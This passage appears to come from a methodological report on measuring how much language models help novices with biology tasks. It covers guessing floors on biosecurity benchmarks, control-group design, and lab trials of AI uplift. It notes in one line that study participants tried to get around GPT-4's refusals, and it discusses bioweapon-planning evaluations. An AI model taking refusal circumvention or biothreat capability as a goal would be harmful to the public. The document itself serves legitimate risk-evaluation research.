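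$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\log p(a \mid q)}{\text{length of } a}$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This version still contains many of the 405 shortcut questions because the researchers started again from the full test, but a model can no longer compare the options.

The table shows accuracy on each version for the researchers' own models, two of them filtered, and for two models from other developers.

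| Model | All 1,273 | 405 shortcut | 868 robust | 1,076 scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about chance |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | about chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

Every model does much worse on the cleaner versions, and the order of the last two models reverses when the options are hidden. The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 9 on the robust ones, which in both cases is about half of the unfiltered model's lead over 25%. The shortcut questions probably contain a mixture of clues and fairly easy biology, since removing biology from the training data should have made little difference if they tested only the ability to spot long answers. Dropping them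 would therefore also discard some evidence of real knowledge.

The robust version still contains clues. The published figures imply that the three models used for the elimination would score between 27% and 34% on the remaining 868 questions from the options alone. A fourth model might do better, because the elimination removed every question that all three answered correctly this way. Chandak and colleagues describe a similar problem with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Earlier researchers had cleaned it up after finding that models could answer much of it without the question, but a model trained on the options alone scored 93% on the cleaned subset, compared with 87% on the original.

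Separate scoring has a different weakness, because a model that can produce the right answer may still assign a low probability to a differently worded version of it. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well several scoring methods agreed with a check of whether the model's own written answer was correct. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, and scoring each answer by its probability reached 0.07. The result may not carry over to biology, where answers are phrases and not formulas, but it is a reason to be careful with low scores on the 1,076 questions.

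### Correcting a score for guessing

Once an evaluator has a floor, there is a standard way to remove it from a score. Suppose that a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *f*, the floor. The expected score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*, and solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

For a raw score of 60% and a floor of 25%, the corrected score is 0.35/0.75, or about 47%. With a floor of 46%, it is 0.14/0.54, or about 26%. From the same answers, we would estimate that the person knows almost half of the material or about a quarter of it, depending on how they guess.

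The correction assumes, often wrongly, that test-takers use the best available clue whenever they don't know an answer. Both filtered models scored about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio, below the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest option, so their corrected scores would be negative. They evidently did not follow the longest-option rule consistently. When a test-taker's strategy is unknown, it is safer to report both corrected scores, 26% and 47%, as a range.

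An evaluator can narrow the range by dividing the questions into those where the longest option is correct and those where it is wrong. A model that scores 85% on the first group and 40% on the second is probably relying on length. If the two scores are about equal, the lower floor is more accurate.

The floor matters most when novices score close to it. If novices score 50% with web search and 80% with a model, the ratio of the raw scores is 1.6. Correcting for a floor of 25% raises the ratio to 2.2, and correcting for a floor of 46% raises it to 8.5. An evaluator who reports uplift as a ratio could therefore make it look much larger or smaller by changing the floor. The difference between the corrected scores varies less, from 40 points with the lower floor to 56 with the higher one.

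### Tests that ask for every correct statement

Some tests list several statements, ask which are true and give credit only if every mark is right. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ ways to mark the list, so random marking succeeds 1 time in 16 with four statements and about 1 time in 1,000 with ten. SecureBio's biology tests have between four and ten statements per question, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a developer's tests of its language model Beam. Answering by elimination is also harder in this format, because the test-taker has to judge each statement separately.

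These low chance levels assume that people guess at random on every statement. If they judge each one correctly with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they get the whole question right with probability *qⁿ*. Someone who judges 70% of statements correctly, perhaps because false ones tend to contain words such as "always", would get 24% of four-statement questions right, compared with 6% by random guessing, but only 3% of ten-statement questions. Evaluators should check for such clues by showing people the statements without the question, as they would with ordinary options.

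### When novices score at the floor

Setting the guessing floor too low makes novices look more knowledgeable than they are. If the test is too hard, novices score at the floor whether they are slightly or far behind the experts, so their scores don't show the size of the gap.

Tests with all-or-nothing credit leave novices especially little room between the guessing floor and expert scores. The expert references in *Beam Model Technical Report* range from 21% to 33% on three such tests. Novices with internet access scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about what random marking would achieve on questions with four statements, but well above what it would achieve on questions with more.

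On a test with ten statements per question, an expert who judges 86% of statements correctly gets all ten right, and so earns full credit, on 22% of the questions. A novice who judges 70% correctly is more than halfway from guessing to the expert's accuracy, but earns full credit on only 3%. A complete beginner who guesses earns it on 0.1%. On a test of 100 questions, the novice would expect full credit on three and the beginner on none, a difference that luck could easily hide.

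Exact-match scoring can hide uplift in the same way. If a language model raised the beginner to the novice's level, the score would rise by less than three points, and a small study might report no effect. Yet the new score would be almost 30 times the old one. Neither figure describes the change well. The share of single statements that people judge correctly would be more informative, rising from 50% to 70%. Adding some easier questions would also help, since a test can only distinguish between beginners if it has questions that some of them can answer.

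### Signs that the floor is wrong

If a model thought to lack domain knowledge scores clearly above the floor, either the floor is too low or the model has more relevant knowledge than the evaluator assumed. The filtered models scored about 34% on the 868 robust questions. Random guessing on that many questions would land more than three points from 25% only about one time in twenty, so luck is unlikely to explain the score. Clues left in the questions or general knowledge of biology could account for the difference.

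A shuffled-question control helps to separate these explanations. The evaluator pairs each question's answer options with the text of an unrelated question and counts how often the model still picks the originally correct option. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes this control and reports that a strategy that never reads the question scores 28%, compared with 25% for chance. If a filtered model stays above chance with the wrong questions attached, it is getting its answers from the options, although it may be using knowledge of biology to do so.

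Floors can also be wrong because a model is bad at taking tests. To rule this out, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU, after removing biology that might teach them the answers. Both models gained only about two points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between the two models.

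A score that falls sharply when the options are hidden is another warning that the options may contain clues. Chandak and colleagues asked models to write their own answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, and used another model to compare these with the correct ones. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. They had kept only questions that two annotators considered answerable without the options, so missing information should not be the main reason for the fall. But writing an answer is harder than recognising one, so a fall of this size can occur even when the options contain no clues.

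The comparison therefore needs a model trained on the material. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models dropped to chance when each answer was scored separately, about nine points below their scores on the robust questions. The unfiltered model lost seven points between the same two tests, so most of the filtered models' drop may reflect a harder format rather than the loss of clues.

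## Comparing novices with and without a model on written and computer tasks

Once an evaluator has established a guessing floor, they can compare novices who have a language model with a control group that has only the internet. The control group needs as much care as the group with the model, because if its members secretly use a chatbot or give up after ten minutes, the gap between the groups no longer measures uplift.

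### Two trials from 2024

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran one of the first controlled comparisons, using models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 15 teams of three people, called cells, that each planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The main comparison used 12 cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two also had one of two models. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. The researchers took the geometric mean of the biology and security scores so that strength in one could not easily make up for weakness in the other.

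Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The control group had only four cells, so the result does not rule out a sizeable benefit from the models. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024), in a commentary on the limits of such studies, quotes a much stronger conclusion from RAND, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. But Mouton and colleagues say that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

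The main comparison also didn't involve novices. The suggested cell was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Three further cells, all with a model, had a different make-up. The two whose members knew little about either biology or models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled model users without a biology background, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the academic literature. Its plan also had only four markers and didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. No cell of novices worked without a model, so the study can't show whether novices gained anything from having one. It does show that the choice of people can matter more than access to a model, which is a serious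 problem when there are only a dozen cells.

OpenAI's trial, published the same month, tested 50 experts and 50 students individually instead of in teams. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the web, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The graders did not know who had used the model. Neither the experts' nor the students' gain in accuracy was statistically significant.

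That last statement depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. It compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks, in two cohorts, a total of 50 comparisons, and tightened the significance threshold to allow for this. If the correction covered all 50, each needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. An evaluator who named total accuracy as the main measure in advance could have reported a positive result from the same answers.

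The students used the standard GPT-4 and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its refusals, while the experts used a research version. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but part of that gain may reflect what people recorded rather than what they had learned. Language models write long, detailed answers, whereas people who search the web don't always write down everything they find.

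RAND's tone had changed by 2025, when Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Unlike a trial, examples of helpful output don't show what the same users would have found by searching. Later controlled studies recruited people with much less background in biology and gave them several models at once and more time per task. They also used more questions with fixed answers, so results depended less on specialists' marks.

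### Running the internet-only group

#### Sources

The control group should have the resources that the imagined attacker would have without a model, and evaluators have set different limits on these. Mouton and colleagues excluded printed material, the dark web and anything not in English. OpenAI let people use any existing source and whatever they already knew. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed rules, which were used in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. The control group could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums, but could not post in them or use email or messaging.

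The ban on asking other people for help preserves the difference between the groups, since an expert on a forum might give the control group the same help that the model gives the other group. But real novices can ask strangers questions, so a study with this rule measures uplift for someone who works alone and probably overstates it for someone with knowledgeable friends.

#### AI summaries in search results

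Search engines now often show a model-written summary above the results, so a participant can use a language model without meaning to. In their study for Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summary. This works as long as participants remember to do it on every search. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on their study's laptops and network to block all known AI tools, including search summaries. Neither method keeps out web pages written with a model.

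A small amount of undisclosed model use in the control group matters most when that group scores low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the control group scored 5.1% and the group with models scored 27.7%. If one control answer in ten had secretly come from a model and been as accurate as the assisted group's answers, the unassisted answers would have scored only 2.6%, because 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 27.7 is about 5.1. The gap between assisted and unassisted scores would then grow only from 22.6 to 25.1 points, but their ratio would double from 5.4 to almost 11.

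#### Detecting banned use

Researchers can more easily check that they blocked participants from using a model than that participants obeyed a rule against using one. Zhang and colleagues used a platform that logged every call to the models on it, but they concede that somebody could have used another model elsewhere. OpenAI warned its control group that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI. It also confiscated the experts' phones and had a proctor watch their screens.

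When Hong and colleagues asked participants afterwards, four of the 76 in the control group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, in at most a quarter of their sessions. By their account, then, AI was used in at most about 1.3% of the group's sessions (4/76 × 0.25), and leaving the four out changed none of the conclusions. The true figure could be higher, since people who break a rule don't always admit it.

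Evaluators can also check participants' notes for signs that the control group used a model. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the notes in their study, and it applied the label "LLM refusal" at least once to 22% of control participants, who should not have had access to a model. Labelling errors may well explain this, because the form asked control participants what a model could have helped them with, so many of them wrote about models. An evaluator should still have somebody read the flagged notes before assuming that the control group worked without a model.

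#### Time

A short time limit hurts the control group more, because searching for an answer takes longer than asking a model. In OpenAI's trial, each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues allowed at least an hour and a half for a single question and asked for a best guess every 30 minutes to track how scores changed. On most task sets, the assisted novices improved over time while the control group's scores hardly changed, so a longer session would probably not have closed the gap.

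That inference is weaker because participants could stop once they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so the flat scores partly reflect people giving up. Someone with a strong motive might spend a week reading a textbook and come back to the question. An evaluator could test whether more time would raise scores by adding a small group that has to use the full time or gets several days.

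#### Pay

Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for written tasks and $50 an hour for programming tasks. They argue that the people doing the written tasks, mostly staff working on site, had little reason to cheat because correct answers earned them nothing extra. That also gave them little reason to try hard. A bonus for correct answers would encourage effort but also cheating, so it makes sense only where the evaluator has already blocked access to the models. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study, which discourages dropping out but doesn't reward copied answers.

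#### Assignment

Studies usually assign each person at random to work either with or without a model. In the crossover design described earlier, each person works in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues used both designs. They randomly assigned each programmer to one condition, while their other participants alternated between tasks with models and tasks without.

When conditions alternate, participants can predict which comes next and might save harder-looking tasks for one condition. The study's code names for the task sets offered some protection, but participants chose their own tasks from a spreadsheet. As in any crossover design, what they learned from a model in one task may also have helped them in the next task without one. Drawing both the task and the condition at random is safer, as is checking whether control scores rise as participants gain experience with the models.

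Whichever design they use, evaluators should train every participant to use a model before assigning groups. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants the same four-hour course before deciding who would have a model. The two groups then differed only in access to a model, and anyone who dropped out during the course did so without knowing their group.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues reported results in February 2026 for models from the first half of 2025. Participants with model access could switch between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study.

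Ten people from what the researchers call non-STEM backgrounds answered written questions from six task sets over two months. Most had degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, although one was studying for a computer science degree. The 47 people in the technical cohort worked on longer computer tasks from two other sets, usually one task each. In the table, "web" means novices with only the internet, and "models" means novices with both the internet and language models.

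| Task set | What participants did | Time limit per task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshot virology experiments on paper | 1.5 hours | Web 5.1%, models 27.7%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answered practical questions about work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | Web 10.4%, models 41.3%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answered questions about standard laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | Models 25.3%, experts 32.5%, model alone 49.2% |
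| LAB-Bench | Interpreted figures, literature, databases and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours | Models 42.2%, model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answered very difficult academic questions | 4 hours | Models 27.8%, best model alone 21.1%, average model alone 10.7% |
| World Class Biology | Wrote short answers to research questions with up to five parts | 6 hours | Higher with models than with the web |
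| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Did three programming tasks | 5 hours | Gene-fragment task: web 16.7%, models 77.8%. Laboratory-robot task: higher with models. Third task: both groups 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | Did a design exercise in six parts | 13 hours | Web 58.2%, models 53.4% |

Novices with models did better than the control group on every set except Long-Form Virology. On the three biology tests that required people to mark every correct statement, the researchers also counted how many marks each answer was off by. The assisted novices were closer at every checkpoint by this measure too, so their gain was not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

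The assisted novices were still often wrong, and often didn't know it. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for control participants who said the same. Somebody working alone on a real project, with no answer key to check against, might not discover such errors for weeks.

### Reading the headline figure

The abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group. This number is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the accuracies whenever access to a model helps. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, the paper puts accuracy at about 5% without models and over 17% with them, which gives

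$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} = \frac{0.205}{0.053} \approx 3.9, \qquad \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4$$

The odds ratio would be 4.16 if the two accuracies weren't rounded. Most readers will take "times more accurate" to mean the ratio of the accuracies, which is about 3.4. Calculating from an odds ratio of 4.16 and a control group accuracy of exactly 5% gives the group with the model an accuracy of 18%, or 3.6 times the control group's, so "about three and a half times" is a fair summary. If we hold the control group at 5%, the ends of the odds ratio's confidence interval correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%, or 2.4 and 5.3 times the control group's.

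The difference between the two kinds of ratio depends on where the control group starts. With *p* for the control group's accuracy and *OR* for the odds ratio, the ratio of accuracies is

$$\frac{OR}{1 - p + p \times OR}$$

At *p* = 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 multiplies accuracy by 3.6. At *p* = 50%, it multiplies accuracy by only 1.6, to 81%. Using 4.16 as the uplift ratio *U* from the first section would therefore overstate *U*, slightly in this study and badly in a study with easier questions.

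The gain of about 12 percentage points is the most stable way to report the result, because with a control score as low as 5%, small changes in that score would change a ratio a lot. The gain needs to be read alongside the assisted novices' score of 17%, since they still got about five questions in six wrong.

### Why models alone often beat assisted novices

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. The novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers. On LAB-Bench, the gap was 18 points.

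Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% of assisted participants asked the models for a direct answer at least once. But 83% also tried to verify what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which of several models to believe. Checking helps less when people can't tell a good source from a bad one, and the researchers observed that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

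This kind of second-guessing hurts scores on all-or-nothing questions. Suppose a model gets half of its answers completely right on questions with six statements, and a novice changes one mark at random in a fifth of all its answers. Every change to a right answer makes it wrong, which lowers the score by 10 points. A change to a wrong answer helps only if the answer had exactly one wrong mark and the novice picks that one. Even if every wrong answer had only one wrong mark, these changes would add less than 2 points, and the novice would finish at about 42%.

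Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers compared the novices with whichever model scored best, which a novice doesn't know in advance. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the paper also gives the average across models, the assisted novices scored 41.3% and the models averaged 41.1%. The novices did about as well as someone who picked a model at random and copied its answers.

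Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, while the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the set had 18 questions, so the lead amounts to about one question, and some participants had found questions from the set online.

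A model's solo score is a poor substitute for measured uplift. An evaluator who assumed that novices using the model would score as well as the model alone would have overestimated their score by 24 points on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and underestimated it by 7 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The solo score is more useful as a warning about how novices with the model may perform in the near future, since copying an answer requires no knowledge of biology and people may learn when to do it.

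However, a novice can copy a question into a model only if somebody has already written it. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice in a real project may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise an incomplete reply. Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study could paste in expert-written questions, so their scores with models may overestimate how well beginners would do if they had to work out the problem themselves. An evaluator could measure this effect by giving some participants only a plain description of what went wrong and having them question the model in their own words.

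### Lessons from the study's failures

#### The paper that both groups had

Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models made no clear difference, with the control group scoring 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%. It was also the only one on which Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main published paper behind the task and two hours to study it. They attribute the result to handing out the paper, which meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it. If so, much of the uplift on this kind of task comes from finding the right information, and novices who have it can reason from it about as well without a model.

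The choice of safeguards depends on whether models only supply information or also help people reason with a source they already have. If they do both, limiting what a model knows and can retrieve would leave a good part of the uplift in place.

But the result doesn't prove the explanation, because nobody did the task without the paper, and the uplift might have been zero there too. The models may also have helped participants less on this task, for instance by refusing requests, as two of the four models did most or all of the time when the researchers ran them alone on it. The sample was small, with at most 15 people in each condition, and the results varied between the six parts. The assisted group was well ahead on one part and behind on three others, so bad advice on some parts could have cancelled out a real benefit on others.

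The gene-fragment task, however, produced the largest gain in the study, from 16.7% to 77.8%. It was a programming exercise, in which finding a key paper was probably not the main obstacle. The models must have helped in some other way, perhaps by writing code or explaining unfamiliar concepts.

To test the explanation, an evaluator would need four groups on the same task, with and without the paper and with and without a model. Let *W* be the score of people with the web only and *M* the score of people who also have a model, with a subscript to show whether they had the paper. The quantity of interest is

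$$D = (M_{\text{no paper}} - W_{\text{no paper}}) - (M_{\text{paper}} - W_{\text{paper}})$$

If models help mainly by finding the paper, *D* should be large and the second bracket close to zero. If they also help with the reasoning, the second bracket should stay clearly positive. The drawback is that detecting a *D* of a given size takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

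The instructions for human participants on the same task also left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the final part, so the researchers graded people on the remaining seven and models on all ten. The error affected both human groups equally, so it can't explain why the gap between them vanished, but it makes any comparison between people and models on this task unreliable. A trial run with two or three people would probably have caught it.

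#### Questions that people could find online

A few participants discovered that questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench, where they thought few questions were affected, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

It is hard to say whether having answers online helped the control group or the model group more. Control participants who find the answer key don't need a model, which would hide uplift, but the models may have seen the same pages in training, which would inflate it. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by searching online for every question before the study and dropping those they find. Private questions are better still. Most of the biology sets in this study were at least hard enough to find that the problem did not arise.

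#### Novices by their own account

The study defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds. In a sample note in the paper's appendix, a control participant on LAB-Bench mentions drawing on past "wet lab work", meaning hands-on laboratory work. That may have been a single undergraduate class, but it may also have been enough to exclude the person under a stricter definition of a novice. A screening test of the kind described earlier might have shown whether it was.

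#### Ten people

The results for all six written task sets come from the same ten people. They answered hundreds of questions between them, which gives a precise estimate of how those ten performed but a much less precise one of how novices in general would perform. If the true uplift varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average uplift estimated from ten people is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, and asking them more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

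An error of that size could not explain the 23-point gap on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it could explain a 5-point gap or most differences between subgroups. Having 40 people each answer a quarter of the questions would yield the same number of answers and cut the uncertainty from this source to about 3 points. The result would also depend less on who happened to be available, which in this study was mostly paid staff.

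## Comparing novices with and without a model in a laboratory

A novice in a laboratory has no expert-written question to paste into a language model, and has to carry out the model's advice by hand. A small mistake may go unnoticed for days, and the novice may then blame the wrong step. We therefore can't infer how much models would help novices in the laboratory from how much the same models helped them on written tasks.

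Advice can also fail because it doesn't match the equipment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. Its instructions frequently mentioned a red button on machines that had none. Switching to a text-based model seemed to solve the problem, but volunteers then complained that its long replies slowed them down. A written test would probably miss both faults, because the people taking it don't have to carry out the instructions on real equipment.

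### The dispute over hands-on skill

People who study biological weapons disagree about how much attackers' inexperience in the laboratory protects the public. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that a model can supply knowledge but not muscle memory or each laboratory's unwritten habits. Equipment drifts out of calibration and breaks, and somebody working in secret can't call a technician or ask a colleague whether a result looks odd.

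Olvera also argues that help with planning changes little while so many physical steps remain difficult. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. A model that made one of those steps certain would raise that chance only to about 1.6%.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak disagree in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a post SecureBio published in October 2026. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to an expert's intuition, which makes the easy skills look as hard to learn as the difficult ones. They rank the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions or diagnosing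 an undocumented failure can take years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

The 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems, have been cited as evidence that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory work. But most of those students had teachers, so the figures show that many people can learn with supervision, while safety frameworks mostly address people working without it.

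### Eight weeks without a teacher

The largest published test of unsupervised beginners is the trial that Hong and colleagues ran for Active Site, a research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants could each attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological sciences, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were probably more able than the average novice, since the 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population.

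The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The filters that block dangerous requests were switched off, so they can't explain a lack of uplift.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

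| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them succeeded. With so few successes, different results for one or two people could have reversed the order, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect at such low success rates.

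Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted average success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which rules out a gain of that size. However, the interval for the observed ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the predicted ratio of 2.25 (27/12). Novices in both groups did so much worse than predicted that even doubling the success rate would have added only a few successes.

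The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk still moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

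#### The single tasks

Participants with models did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive. On that task, they succeeded about six days sooner and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The p-value for the success rate was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended nearly every session. Both values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit and give roughly half the p-value of a two-sided test. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. The evidence that models helped with the cells is therefore suggestive, though the shorter time and fewer attempts are also consistent with a benefit.

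To make better use of the sparse data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the tasks as related and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the model group did slightly worse. The estimate is above 1 because it also uses results from tasks where people with models did better. Combining tasks this way is reasonable if models help similarly across them, but misleading if models help with some and give bad advice on others. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after the trial, so the figure of 1.4 needs confirmation from a new trial.

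#### Progress short of success

Because pass-or-fail results don't show how far people got, Hong and colleagues split all the tasks except the warm-up into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 steps, all except completing the DNA task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17, with the same exception.

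This is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts more often will tend to lead at the later steps too. Some early steps also require very little, such as reporting that one had begun or requesting any materials. A separate analysis avoids this double counting by using only the furthest step each person reached. In that analysis, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

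The choice of steps also matters. In each group, 13% of people passed the halfway mark that the researchers had set for virus production. In the model group, 18% passed the final mark, even though the halfway mark was supposed to be easier. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers had cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original because they had provided only small quantities of material.

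#### The help came in an unexpected place

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5% for assembling DNA, but only from 53% to 58% for the work with cells. In the trial, models helped more with the cells than with the DNA.

A lack of hands-on skill seems unlikely to fully explain this result. Keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and a trained eye, which are hard to learn from text. The DNA task begins with a problem that people can solve at a computer, so it should have suited a language model well.

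### A planning error counted as a failure of hands

Before starting the laboratory work, participants in the DNA task had to choose a combination of materials and a method that would work with them. They had the data they needed to make the choice, but had to interpret it correctly.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues originally coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones, which made planning look easy. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded. The other 44 seemed to have known what to use and then failed at the bench, which would strongly support the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier.

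Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. Many participants had requested several items that included the right ones, so their requests did not show that they knew which items were right. The notebooks showed that many of them then used a wrong combination.

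Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 people had the wrong materials, including the four identified in the original coding. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

| Stage, model group only | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
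| Right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Right method as well | No separate step | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those whose plan counted as right | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

The overall success rate of the 60 people who requested materials is the chance of having a workable plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out:

$$\frac{56}{60} \times \frac{12}{56} = 0.93 \times 0.21 = 0.20$$

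$$\frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} = 0.48 \times 0.41 = 0.20$$

Both versions give 20% because nobody's result changed. Among the 48 people who requested materials and failed, the original coding implies 4 planning errors and 44 failures at the bench, while the recoding gives 31 and 17.

The two versions also lead to different predictions about better models. If a future model gave all 60 people a workable plan, about 13 would succeed at a bench success rate of 21%, one more than in the trial, and about 25 would succeed at a rate of 41%. A developer who relied on the original coding could conclude that better advice would hardly matter, when it might double the number of successes.

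#### How far the recoding can go

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can tell whether the people with wrong plans would also have failed at the bench with right ones. They say only that the success rate for hands-on work could be as high as 41%. People who plan carefully probably work carefully too, so the 29 people with right plans may have been more skilled than the others. If everyone had been given a right plan, the total number of successes could have been anywhere from 12, if none of the 31 people with wrong plans had then succeeded, to 43, if all of them had. The estimate of 25 assumes that the 31 were as skilled as the 29.

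Coding people by their last attempt adds some uncertainty. A participant might have started with a workable plan, failed through clumsiness, blamed the plan and switched to a worse one. The recoding counts this as a planning failure. Comparing first and last attempts would show how often this happened.

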